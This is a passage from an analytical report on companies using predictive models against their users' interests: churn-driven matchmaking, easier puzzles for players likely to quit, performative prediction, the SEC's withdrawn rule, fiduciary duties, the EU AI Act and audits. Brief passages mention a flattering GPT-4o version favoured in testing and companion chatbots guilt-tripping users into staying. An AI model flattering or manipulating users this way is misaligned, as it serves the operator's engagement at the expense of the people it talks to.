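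The system looks at every possible pair of waiting players. It uses their skill ratings to estimate the probability of each result, and a churn model to estimate how likely each player is to leave after that result. The cost of pairing player i with player j is

Σ P(result) × [i's churn risk after that result + j's churn risk after that result],

where the sum covers a win, a loss and a draw. A standard algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

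Suppose four players are waiting for a match. Two are strong and have each lost their last two matches, and two are weaker and have each won their last two. A strong player beats a weaker one 90% of the time, two equally strong players are each equally likely to win, and there are no draws. The table applies EA's churn figures to these invented players.

| | Risk of leaving if the system pairs equals | Risk of leaving if it pairs strong with weak |
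|---|---|---|
| Each strong player | 3.90% | 2.94% |
| Each weaker player | 4.30% | 4.78% |
| Average | 4.10% | 3.86% |

The system would choose the unequal matches. The strong players get the win they need, and the weaker ones almost certainly lose, which makes them a little more likely to leave. Because the system minimises the total risk of players leaving, it will give one player a worse match whenever that does more to keep another player than to drive the first away.

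Chen and colleagues prove that pairing by skill can also be the best policy, but only if a player's churn risk depends solely on the next result, draws keep more people in the game than wins and losses do, and equal players draw more often than unequal ones. In EA's data, about 20% of matches ended in a draw however unequal the players were, so pairing by skill would have had no advantage in this game even if the other two conditions held.

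### The simulated gains

The researchers had data on 36.9 million one-on-one matches by 1.68 million players in the first half of 2016. For their simulation, they trained a churn model to predict whether a player would go eight hours without another match. Its inputs included the results, timing and goal difference of the player's last ten matches. They then simulated 10,000 rounds of matchmaking for each of five pool sizes and counted how many players stayed.

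| Players waiting | Stayed, random pairs | Stayed, pairs of similar skill | Stayed, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.81 | 52.52 | 51.90 |
| 200 | 103.97 | 103.96 | 104.24 |
| 300 | 156.09 | 156.05 | 157.50 |
| 400 | 207.09 | 207.43 | 209.37 |
| 500 | 259.65 | 259.24 | 261.19 |

Chen and colleagues report that the new system kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than pairing by skill. The average leaves out the smallest pool, in which pairing by skill kept 1.2% more. They also calculate that the advantage would grow to 15% over 20 rounds, since 1.007²⁰ ≈ 1.15. But nearly half of the simulated players left after each round. At that rate, only about two in a million would remain after 20 rounds, so a 15% advantage would amount to very few extra players.

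A more basic limitation is that the simulation used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to determine which simulated players left. The results therefore show how much the system would gain if the model were right about people, but not whether it is.

The researchers say a company could replace retention with another goal, such as playing time "or even spending". If the goal were spending, the system would look for the matches after which players buy the most. It might pair a player who often buys weapons with an opponent who has a better weapon.

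### What is known about its use

The EA paper reports only simulations and does not say whether EA planned to use the system. EA's *Matchmaking Tests Update* (2026) describes a more conventional approach in the shooting game Apex Legends. The software first looks for opponents of similar skill, then accepts wider skill gaps if it can't find any. EA had recently doubled the wait before accepting wider gaps, from 30 to 60 seconds, and found far fewer mismatches. The article mentions retention as a benefit of playing with friends but doesn't mention forecasting who will leave. This is some evidence that Apex Legends doesn't use such a system, though a company might not advertise one, and EA publishes many other games.

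Other companies have continued the research. *EnMatch* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues), from a team at the Chinese games company NetEase, proposes a matchmaking system that aims for both fair matches and higher engagement. *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems* (linxiagong, 2025), by a researcher who worked on matchmaking from 2017 to 2021, reports that some patterns of wins and losses made players more likely to return on the same day, but a sudden win after a losing streak often made them less likely to. A system that simply followed these data might prolong players' losing streaks.

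linxiagong calls this "rage retention" and expects such players to quit for good in the end. The post recommends measures that capture later churn, and a manual rule that gives players easier opponents after several defeats.

This seems to contradict EA's figures, in which players who won after two losses had the lowest churn. Both could be true, because EA's table counts players who stayed away for a week, while linxiagong describes returns on the same day. Someone who finally wins may stop for the day, satisfied, and play again tomorrow. If so, a company would make that player lose again if it measured retention over a few hours, but let them win if it measured retention over a week.

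### Keeping some players at the expense of others

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, worked out how a company should match players to maximize engagement if it plans many matches ahead. In their simplest model, players are either strong or weak, a strong player always beats a weak one, players of equal skill each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits. The best policy makes as many matches as possible between strong players who are one loss away from quitting and weak players who are not.

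For example, 100 strong players have just lost and 100 weak players have just won. If the company pairs them by skill, half of the strong players lose again and quit. If it pairs strong with weak, every strong player wins and nobody quits, but all 100 weak players are now one loss from quitting. The table shows how many more rounds the players play in total if the company pairs everyone by skill after this round.

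| | This round pairs players by skill | This round pairs strong with weak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strong players | 300 | 600 |
| 100 weak players | 500 | 400 |
| Everyone | 800 | 1,000 |

One round of unequal matches therefore increases total play by 25%. The strong players were likely to leave, and the company keeps them by matching them with weak players who would probably have stayed anyway. A low churn score can lead to worse treatment for a player, much as it did for loyal customers of British insurers.

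The gains look smaller with real data. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the association that published the study, says the researchers analysed 5.4 million matches on the chess site Lichess. They estimated how wins and losses affected the chance that a player would quit, and calculated that the best matchmaking policy would increase engagement by 4 to 6% compared with pairing by skill. This figure is also a calculation, since nobody assigned opponents to real Lichess players this way. INFORMS mentions gains of up to 50%, but only under certain theoretical conditions.

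In *Online Appendix*, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei varied the mix of strong and weak players and how many past matches affected the decision to quit. The gains ranged from 3.2 to 6.9%. Random pairing did 1.5 to 7.8% worse than pairing players of similar skill, so fair matches appear to matter more on Lichess than they did in the EA simulation. The EA researchers had suggested that the benefit would keep compounding, but the appendix proves that the total is finite, since players eventually quit under every policy.

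The final version of the study, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, considers two other unpopular ways to keep people playing. When most players are weak, letting them pay for an advantage can increase overall engagement by changing how many players are strong. Companies also use software-controlled opponents, or bots, and better matchmaking could reduce the share of bots by 3% without reducing engagement. Players may prefer human opponents, but the weak players in the example probably dislike losing, which isn't a concern with a bot that loses on purpose.

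### Easier puzzles for players about to quit

A mobile games company has tested a similar idea on real people. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) reports the test, which followed more than 300,000 players of a free puzzle game for 12 weeks. The company used a forecast to find players at higher risk of leaving and gave them increasingly easy puzzles, for example by putting more pieces of the same colour on the board. A randomly chosen holdout group got the usual puzzles whatever their risk.

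The company sells "extras" that make a puzzle easier. Players given easier puzzles bought fewer extras in each round. But they played on one more day and for ten more rounds in a month than the holdout group, according to a summary by Columbia Business School, and spent more overall. The researchers calculated that easier puzzles increased advertising revenue by 21% and revenue from purchases by as much as 79%.

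Much of the additional spending went on "gates", which appear every 20 levels from level 40 onwards and make players wait five days or pay about a dollar to continue. Easier puzzles bring players to a gate sooner and with more enthusiasm. Netzer calls the result "a win-win strategy", and for many players it probably is, because they have more fun and most never pay anything. But the experiment measured play and spending, which would also rise if some players found it harder to stop.

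### Learning and steering

Economists have worried for a century about forecasts that change what they predict. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would alter the economy and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the modern theory of the same name, begins with Morgenstern.

A model's risk is its expected loss, which usually means its average error, on a given set of data. Its performative risk is its expected loss on data that the model itself has shifted. In symbols,

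PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where θ is the model, z is what the operator records about a user, ℓ is the loss, and D(θ) describes how users behave once the operator has put the model to use. If φ is the operator's current model, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's error on users as they behave now, and the operator reduces it by learning more about them. The part in square brackets is the change in error caused by users' reactions to the new model. The operator can make this change negative by steering users towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

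A hypothetical game company predicts which of its users will play tomorrow. Half are regulars, who return 70% of the time, and half are occasional players, who return 30% of the time. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the user returns and 0 otherwise.

| Model's predictions for regular and occasional players | Error on users as they behave now | Error after they react |
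|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The model that predicts 70% and 30% has learned the difference between regular and occasional players. If the company uses the model that predicts 90% and 10%, it sends daily rewards to the players expected to return and ignores the others, so 90% of the regulars and only 10% of the occasional players come back. This model describes the company's current users no better than a guess of 50% for everyone, but it becomes the most accurate of the three because using it changes what players do.

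If the company retrains on the new data, it will get the same predictions of 90% and 10% and see no reason to change them. The survey calls such a model performatively stable and compares it to an echo chamber. Lenders can have the same problem when a high interest rate contributes to the default they predicted. The survey also cites work by Martin (2023) on "predatory predictions", where an operator has a financial reason to prefer false positives. For example, a betting firm might wrongly predict that someone will bet tonight and send them a bonus. If they then bet, the firm earns money and its records show a correct forecast.

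Most operators care more about profit than accuracy, and few would drive away their occasional players to get a better forecast. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out in *Performative Power* that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective. An operator that trains a model on past records is trying to profit from users as they are. One that chooses between models by A/B test judges them by what users do afterwards, so it favours whichever model changes users most profitably. OpenAI's test of the flattering version of GPT-4o favoured steering in this sense, even if nobody at the company intended to steer users.

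### Performative power

How much an operator can gain by steering depends on how much it can change what users do. Hardt and colleagues measure this with performative power:

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the group of users and the sum runs over everyone in it. F is the set of changes the operator could make to its algorithm. For each user u, z(u) is their current behaviour and z_f(u) is what they would do after change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, for example as a difference in hours watched. P is therefore the average change in behaviour under whichever algorithm would change it most. (Strictly, P is a supremum, which also covers cases where no single algorithm reaches the maximum.)

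Because dist is never negative, increases and decreases do not cancel out. In the example with four waiting players, switching to unequal matches reduces the average risk of leaving by 0.24 percentage points. But it changes each strong player's risk by 0.96 points and each weaker player's by 0.48, so performative power over the risk of leaving is at least 0.72 points, three times the change a company would see in its overall retention rate.

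An operator's power is at least as large as the effect of any one change to its algorithm, so demonstrating that power doesn't require testing every possible algorithm. Hardt and colleagues take an example from a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), who used data on ads close to the cut-off between the first and second positions. Ads in second place got about 0.0233 clicks per impression. Moving an ad to first place added 0.0048, a 21% increase, or about five more clicks per thousand impressions.

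The search company's performative power over clicks is therefore at least 0.0048, assuming that the ads one person sees do not affect what another person clicks. It could be much higher, because the company can do more than swap two ads. A randomised browser experiment has since measured similar effects in ordinary search results.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that power limits what an operator can gain by steering. If θ_learn is the best model for users as they behave now, and θ_steer is the model with the lowest performative risk, then

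PR(θ_learn) ≤ PR(θ_steer) + 4 × L × P,

where L is how sensitive the loss is to changes in users' data. When P is zero, steering gains nothing and the operator may as well learn. In economics, a small firm in a competitive market is similarly stuck with the market price.

In one theoretical model of a market, an operator has more power to steer users if it can treat each one differently, and less if they have good alternatives. Competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. But that result assumes users choose whichever firm serves them better, which is a poor description of a gambler chasing losses or someone attached to a chatbot.

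A regulator can't tell from performative power whether users are worse off, because the ad in first place might be for a better product. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the measure to find markets that deserve a closer look, and say that showing harm requires further arguments.

### Four possible boundaries

One could try to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of a forecast by asking whether the action changes behaviour, whether the operator gains by the change, whether the user would object if told, or whether the score is high because of a weakness. The table tries these questions on four actions:

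- A telephone company offers a discount to a customer it expects to leave.
- A betting firm sends a bonus to a gambler who is chasing losses.
- A betting firm locks a gambler's account for a week because a harm model gives them a high score.
- An insurer charges more to a customer it expects to renew.

| Action | Changes behaviour? | Operator gains by the change? | User would object if told? | Score high because of a weakness? |
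|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Yes, if it works | Yes | Probably not | Usually not |
| Bonus | Yes, if it works | Yes | Perhaps not until later | Yes |
| Forced break | Yes | No, at least at first | Often, at the time | Yes |
| Renewal surcharge | Hardly | No | Yes | Often |

Whether an action changes behaviour is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because an operator can compare users with a holdout group. The answer also determines whether the action is steering. But steering can help people, as with a forced break or the reminders that got New York students to apply for financial aid. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describes a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. The warnings are meant to help schools keep those pupils, which would make the forecasts wrong. A rule against changing behaviour would forbid all of these measures but allow the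 renewal surcharge.

Asking whether the operator gains from the change distinguishes the forced break from the bonus, but it is less useful for distinguishing the bonus from the discount, which also makes money. Most honest trade benefits both sides, and the puzzle company earned more by giving people an easier game. The answer can also change with the law, even when the customer gets the same protection. A betting firm loses stakes during a forced break, but it may gain overall if the break saves it from a Gambling Commission fine.

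A user's objection is harder to interpret, because it depends on when they are asked and what the operator has told them. A gambler who has just lost $500 may welcome a bonus and be angry about a locked account, then feel the opposite a month later. It seems fairer to ask what they would say when calm and well informed, but then the operator or a regulator has to guess. The guess is easy for renewal prices, since most of the home insurance customers in the FCA's survey thought price walking (raising the price year after year for customers who renew) was unfair.

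The person who objects may also be someone other than the user with the high score. A customer who gets a discount for threatening to leave has little to complain about, but a loyal customer who pays full price might object. In the matchmaking example, the strong players might be embarrassed to learn why they won, but the weaker players have a better complaint, because the company gave them matches they were almost certain to lose. If an operator wouldn't want to explain its choice to everyone affected, it should probably take that as a warning.

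Asking about weakness gets closest to what is wrong with the bonus. The gambler scores high because they can't easily stop, and the firm profits from that. But a harm model gives high scores for the same reason, so this question alone would also rule out the forced break. And a score doesn't show why someone keeps playing. *Behavioral Market Design for Online Gaming Platforms*, a study of online chess, finds that some people tend to stop playing after a loss and others after a win. In an earlier version, Avoyan and Khubulashvili describe the second type as people who "keep playing until a win". A site could keep them there longer by making them lose. Some of them enjoy the challenge and others can't bear to stop on a defeat, but they can look identical in the data because both play another game.

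Combining two of the questions works better for these four actions. There is a strong objection to an operator making money from a user because of that user's weakness. This objection applies to the bonus and, for customers who stay because they find it hard to compare prices, the renewal surcharge, but not to the discount or the forced break. It covers the surcharge only if we count what the operator gains from the action itself, since the insurer gains nothing from any change in behaviour.

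The combined rule still doesn't cover the weaker players in the matchmaking example, who have no particular psychological weakness and are just useful opponents. It is also hard to apply to chatbots, since return visits don't show whether a user depends on the chatbot or finds it useful.

### Exploitation without steering

An operator that wants to steer users needs a forecast of who will respond most, while one that wants to raise prices for loyal customers needs a forecast of who will respond least. DraftKings' elasticity score was meant to find people who would respond strongly to a promotion, while an insurer deciding whom to charge more looks for people who will hardly respond to a higher price.

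The insurer only needs to learn accurately what its customers are already like. Some personal pricing is similar, as when the richer buyer in the earlier example paid $10 more for a jacket they would have bought anyway.

Measuring performative power can still reveal the surcharge, but only with the right data. Suppose an insurer raises the premium for a thousand customers from £300 to £385. At £300, 980 of them would renew. At £385, 970 of those 980 renew, and the other 20 customers leave either way. If z(u) records whether a customer renews, the average change is one percentage point. If it records how much each customer pays the insurer for the renewal, the average change is about £85, because 970 people pay £85 more and ten no longer pay £300. A regulator that looked only at whether customers stayed would conclude that the insurer had almost no influence over them.

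## Ways to handle the conflict between operator and user

A regulator can address the conflict directly by asking whether an operator's forecasting tool favours the operator over its users, rather than measuring how far the operator changes users' behaviour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers and investment advisers, proposed a rule of this kind in July 2023. Firms would have had to check their own tools and correct any that favoured the firm over its customers. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025, before it took effect.

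### The SEC's proposal

Brokers and advisers had conflicts of interest before they used algorithms. A broker paid a commission on each trade earns more when customers trade more often. An adviser paid a percentage of the assets it manages earns more when a client transfers money to it from a workplace pension. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), predictive tools can spread such a conflict to all of a firm's customers very quickly, and the firm may not notice.

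The rule would have applied to any "covered technology", meaning an algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A neural network that suggests investments would have counted, and so would a spreadsheet that uses past correlations to divide a client's savings between shares and bonds, but not a web page that only shows an account balance. The rule would have covered these technologies only when a firm used them in dealing with investors, for example in a notification, an advertisement, or an email in which a broker passed on a model's suggestion. Back-office work such as settling trades would have been exempt.

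A firm using such a technology would have had to take three steps:

1. Identify any conflict of interest. A conflict existed if the technology took the firm's interest into account at all, however little weight it had. The firm had to test the technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically afterwards.
2. Decide whether the conflict placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
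3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

The second step matters because many conflicts are harmless. An adviser's model of a possible investment might show the client's likely return next to the adviser's fee. This is a conflict, but the adviser can keep the model if clients do equally well whether or not it includes the fee. If low fees lead the model to reject investments that would be good for clients, it puts the adviser's interest first.

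In a hypothetical example of the third step, a trading app chooses which prompt to show based on the sum of each prompt's value to the investor and the revenue it brings the firm.

| Prompt | Value to investor | Revenue to firm | Both added | Investor's value only | Investor's value counted twice, plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to an index fund | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Try trading options | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

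The app promotes options because of the revenue. Removing revenue from the score eliminates the conflict. Counting the investor's value twice, which the SEC calls a "counterweight", neutralises the effect here. But if options brought in 10 instead of 6, they would win again by 18 to 17, so the firm has to choose a counterweight large enough for every case it can foresee. It also has to measure the value to the investor, which is much harder than measuring revenue.

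Some models are too complex for a firm to tell whose interest they favour. The SEC said that a firm in this position should generally assume the model favours the firm, and either neutralise the conflict or stop using the model.

### Prompts in a trading app

Existing rules required brokers to put customers first when they recommended an investment. But companies such as Robinhood, whose customers choose their own trades, argued that they made no recommendations. When the SEC asked for comments in 2021 on the features these companies' apps use to hold people's attention, it received more than 2,300. A professional game designer wrote that friends who had taken up day trading through the apps now "talk more like gamblers than actual investors".

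The proposal covered these features whether or not they amounted to a recommendation. A game-like prompt to trade more often, or to open an account for trading options or trading with borrowed money, would create a conflict of interest if it raised the firm's profits. The firm would then have to decide whether the prompt put the firm's interest first.

Firms could still use predictive tools to advertise for new customers, which every business needs. But the SEC warned that a conflict could arise if a chatbot approached only people whose online data showed they were heavy gamblers, because they might buy the riskiest and most profitable products. Critics accuse DraftKings of doing something close to this.

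The SEC seems too lenient in another of its examples. A firm's software sends investors a message to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of the money on which the firm earns fees. The SEC counts this as a conflict but says the firm could reasonably conclude that it was not putting its own interests first, because the message may stop people from selling in a panic. But if the message is good for investors, they needed it before the firm began to lose fees.

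### The objections and the withdrawal

An adviser can often handle a conflict by disclosing it and getting the client's informed consent. The SEC doubted that this would work for predictive tools, which interact with investors constantly, draw on huge datasets and learn how each person behaves. An accurate disclosure would be long, technical and out of date as soon as the model changed. Firms can also do better than disclosure by running experiments to measure how their own interest affects what investors do, and then removing the effect. I would give this second argument more weight, because investors cannot run those experiments, however much the firm tells them.

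Critics saw this as a major change. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers* calls it a move away from the "traditional disclosure-centered approach" and says firms would have needed extensive governance and testing systems. The Financial Services Institute complained in *Recent Predictive Data Analytics SEC Rule Proposal Could Have Chilling Effect* (2023) that the SEC was proposing so many rules at once that firms had too little time to respond.

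The most convincing objection was that the proposal was too broad. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023) points out that "covered technology" went well beyond what most people would call predictive analytics. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, said the rule would reach almost any technology used in marketing, research or even investor education. The SEC had already said that simple tools would need only simple checks. There is also a good reason to define the technology broadly, since a few fixed rules can often produce much the same result as a neural network. But a firm would have had to record a conflict whenever its own interest had any weight, and many of those records would have been useless. A rule limited to software that ranks products or sends prompts to ordinary investors would have covered the worst cases at a lower cost.

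The SEC's commissioners had approved the proposal by only 3 votes to 2, according to DarrowEverett's *Danger, Does Not Compute*. In June 2025, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, the agency withdrew it along with 13 others. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* links the decision to President Trump's order pausing pending rules and to Atkins's wish to reduce burdens on firms. The withdrawal notice, the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says any future rule would need a new proposal. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how honestly firms would have judged their own conflicts.

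### What each remedy leaves to the operator

The SEC's proposed rule would have let firms keep their models and judge for themselves, at least at first, whether they were treating customers fairly. Other remedies leave different choices to the operator.

| Remedy | What the operator must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users about the forecast or its own interest | Make the same forecast and act on it in the same way |
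| Consent | Get users to agree first | Anything they have agreed to |
| Price parity | Charge existing customers no more than new ones | Raise the price for both, or launch a cheaper brand |
| Ban on a use | Stop acting on the forecast in a particular way | Use the forecast for anything else |
| Duty of loyalty | Avoid acting against users' interests | Judge what those interests are, until a court disagrees |
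| Separate harm team | Let staff without revenue targets decide whom to protect | Set the team's budget and powers |

Disclosure and consent leave operators the most discretion, and there is little evidence that either changes much. The warning and labels in the sponsored book experiments had a small and uncertain effect, and New York's pricing notice probably does little for individual shoppers. After the Court of Appeal's decision in *RTM*, a click may be enough to show consent, even from an addicted gambler.

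Price parity has some of the best evidence, since the FCA's rule for British insurers seems to have lowered motor premiums slightly. It is also fairly easy to enforce, but only where the regulator has a price to compare with, and there is no such benchmark for how a chatbot says goodbye. Parity could work for casino bonuses, because a casino that had to offer every customer the same bonus could no longer use an elasticity score to decide who got one.

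A ban is clearer than a duty to be fair, but the regulator has to know in advance which use to forbid. The AI ban in New York's draft gambling rules, for example, might leave betting firms free to target promotions with simpler software. Bans on raising credit limits unless the customer asks are harder to avoid, because they apply however the bank makes its decision. However, the evidence that they help customers comes from simulations.

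DraftKings shelved the model that a separate group was developing, so separating the harm team from the revenue team would not have been enough there. A harm team needs the power to take customers off a marketing list without asking the marketing team. It also needs a measure of success other than revenue, or it will face pressure to set its threshold too high.

Wall Street offers a rough test of this remedy. In the early 2000s, American regulators separated banks' share analysts from their investment bankers, who had wanted favourable reports on the companies they served. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that afterwards, analysts whose bank did business with a company were no more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares. Separation apparently reduced the bias, but these analysts were still reluctant to publish a negative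 view of the company, and recommendations as a whole became less informative.

### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act loyally for another person, as a lawyer does for a client. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should have similar duties to their users. The argument runs roughly as follows:

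1. The law imposes special duties on doctors and lawyers because their clients have to reveal sensitive information, depend on their skill, and cannot easily check what they do.
2. Users are in much the same position with companies that collect their data, and these companies invite their trust.
3. The companies should therefore have duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, and should not use people's data against them.

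Another of Balkin's reasons for treating companies as fiduciaries was that it could allow Congress to regulate them without breaching the First Amendment. American companies often defend their use of data as free speech, but a lawyer who sells a client's secrets cannot rely on that defence.

The proposed duties are narrower than a doctor's. A company could still make money from users' data, including by showing them advertisements, and would not have to warn them about every bad decision. But a map app could not send a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for it and call this the best route, an example Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave in an article for *The Atlantic*.

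In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea that technology companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to be loyal to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company earns more by keeping users online for longer than is good for them, its directors cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen compare such a company to a doctor who treats patients for free and earns a living by helping other businesses sell them things. They argue that a duty weak enough to leave that business intact would achieve little, and might make the business look respectable while distracting lawmakers from the companies' market power.

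Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have no duty to break the law for shareholders. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply, just as they comply with pollution limits that reduce profits. Andrew Tuch adds in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that many financial companies, such as American investment advisers, already have shareholders and owe fiduciary duties to their clients.

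I think these replies answer the legal objection but not the economic one. Directors can obey a duty of loyalty, but the duty would threaten any business that depends on acting against its users. A map app can stop selling detours and still make money, but a casino makes its money from gamblers' losses, so it is hard to see how it could be fully loyal to them. For casinos, a narrower duty would make more sense, such as not using a customer's data to increase their losses once there are signs of harm.

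Some evidence from finance suggests that loyalty duties help. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared sales of deferred annuities, a type of retirement product, in American states that impose a fiduciary duty on brokers and states that do not. It found that the duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. This result may not carry over to other industries, because an annuity's return is much easier to measure than whether a chatbot serves its users well.

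### The European Union's bans

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern influence over people's behaviour. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. Regulators can fine a company that breaks either ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| | Ban on manipulation | Ban on exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
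| Effect on behaviour | Distorts it materially by making an informed decision appreciably harder, and so leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Distorts it materially |
| Harm | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely |

Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it just wanted more users to return. It might still argue that a tactic its chatbot picked up from users' ratings was not "purposefully" manipulative.

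The other conditions exclude much of what this report has described. An insurer's renewal surcharge hardly changes what customers do, so it probably does not distort their behaviour, and £85 a year may not be significant harm. Inattention is not on the list of vulnerabilities. Under the Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Simple software that follows rules written entirely by people does not count as AI under the Act.

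A casino bonus that an AI system sends to an addicted gambler is a stronger case. The losses can be ruinous, and a gambling disorder might count as a disability, though this is debatable. Severe poverty could qualify as an economic situation. But a regulator would still have to show that the bonus changed the gambler's behaviour, and would probably need the casino's own experiments to do so.

Companion chatbots are harder to judge. A message that makes someone feel guilty for saying goodbye may well be manipulative, but another minute of conversation does little harm. The preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, so months of dependence could be harmful enough to count. It is too early to say whether either ban has changed what companies do.

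### What users can do alone

Users can sometimes protect themselves without help from a regulator. In an earlier test of twelve chatbots, a short request removed the bias towards sponsored products. But an operator may notice what users are doing and adjust. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) models this as a game between a user who rewords a search and a website that tries to work out what the user wants.

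Their first example is a search for headphones on a large shopping site. When they sorted the results by price, the first result was a charging cord, and headphones did not outnumber accessories until the seventh page. Setting a maximum price of $19 worked much better, although the second result cost $21.

Rewording a request can help only if the site would lose money by ignoring what the user wants. Suppose the site earns a $3 commission for listing an expensive headset first, but loses $5 in future business if the user wanted a cheap one. Ignoring a request for cheap headsets then loses it $2, so it has a reason to list them first. If the commission is $6, the site gains $1 by ignoring the request, and rewording won't help.

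When the site does take the user's request into account, a vaguer request can get better results than an honest one. In another example, a site sells four headsets. It estimates the user's preferences and shows only the headsets whose average rank under that estimate is better than 1.9.

| What the user tells the site | Site's estimate of the four ranks | Headsets shown |
|---|---|---|
| The exact order | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
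| The best two are equally good | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 | 2 |
| All four are equally good | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 |

The user gets a second good headset by exaggerating a little, but nothing by exaggerating too much. Aryal and colleagues wrote software to find how much to exaggerate and ran it on five real datasets, including 14 million Amazon listings. But they invented the biases, so the tests show that the method is practical on large datasets, not that it would work against a real shop.

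A companion study, *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026), considers users who alter the data from which a model learns. Suppose the score a lender wants to give an applicant is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the applicant always wants a score that is higher by b. The lender knows this and discounts what the applicant reports. At best, the applicant can credibly distinguish n categories, where n is the largest whole number for which 2 × b × n × (n − 1) < 1.

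| Difference in interests, b | Categories the lender will believe |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the report tells the lender nothing |

If b is 0.05, for example, the applicant can credibly say only whether the right score is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The top category is the widest because the lender expects applicants to exaggerate upwards.

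The results are more encouraging when the data describe several things at once. Under certain assumptions, users benefit from being exact where their interests match the operator's and vague only where they conflict. Someone buying headphones could tell a shop exactly which size and colour they want but say little about their budget.

In tests on four real datasets with two types of model, altering the data gave users a better average result in all eight combinations, though several gains were small and uncertain. When the researchers added noise to the learning process, users did worse on the census data. The tests also used a generous baseline, a model that ignored users' data completely, so they don't show that altered data would beat honest data.

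Both studies assume that the user knows what the operator wants, and the second also assumes that the operator cannot check what the user reports. Many of the operators described earlier don't need users to report anything. A casino records every bet, so a gambler can mislead its model only by gambling differently, and a bank can see whether a customer pays off their card in full each month. The least attentive customers are also unlikely to use these defences, which take effort and some suspicion. A browser extension or an AI assistant could do this for them, but its developer might earn commissions from the same shops.

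## Audits that could detect a lean toward the operator

The SEC's abandoned rule would have made firms check their own tools for signs of favouring the firm, but it largely let firms choose the tests. Several suitable tests exist, but most need records that only the operator holds: the scores, the actions that followed, and what users did afterwards.

### Counting errors by direction

Most accuracy tests treat a forecast that is too high the same as one that is too low. An auditor looking for directional bias has to keep the two apart. Suppose a harm model gives each of 10,000 users a 2% chance of developing a gambling problem within a year. If the model is calibrated, about 200 of them will. The auditor finds 340. Chance alone would make the number vary with a standard deviation of

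√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14,

so 340 is ten standard deviations too many. When users have different scores, the general formula is

z = (observed cases − sum of the forecasts) / √(sum of p × (1 − p)),

where p is each user's forecast. A large positive z means that the model understates harm, which suits an operator that loses revenue whenever it steps in. The auditor should decide in advance which sign favours the operator, since otherwise almost any error could support an accusation.

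The formula assumes that users develop problems independently, but a World Cup might cause problems for many of them at once. If the correlation between any two users is only 0.001, the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 46, and the 140 additional cases amount to three standard deviations instead of ten.

A model can also pass this test overall while failing where the money is. In another invented example, the total is exactly right.

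| Users | Number | Forecast cases | Observed cases | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spenders | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | +9.0 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 180 | 140 | −3.0 |
| All users | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

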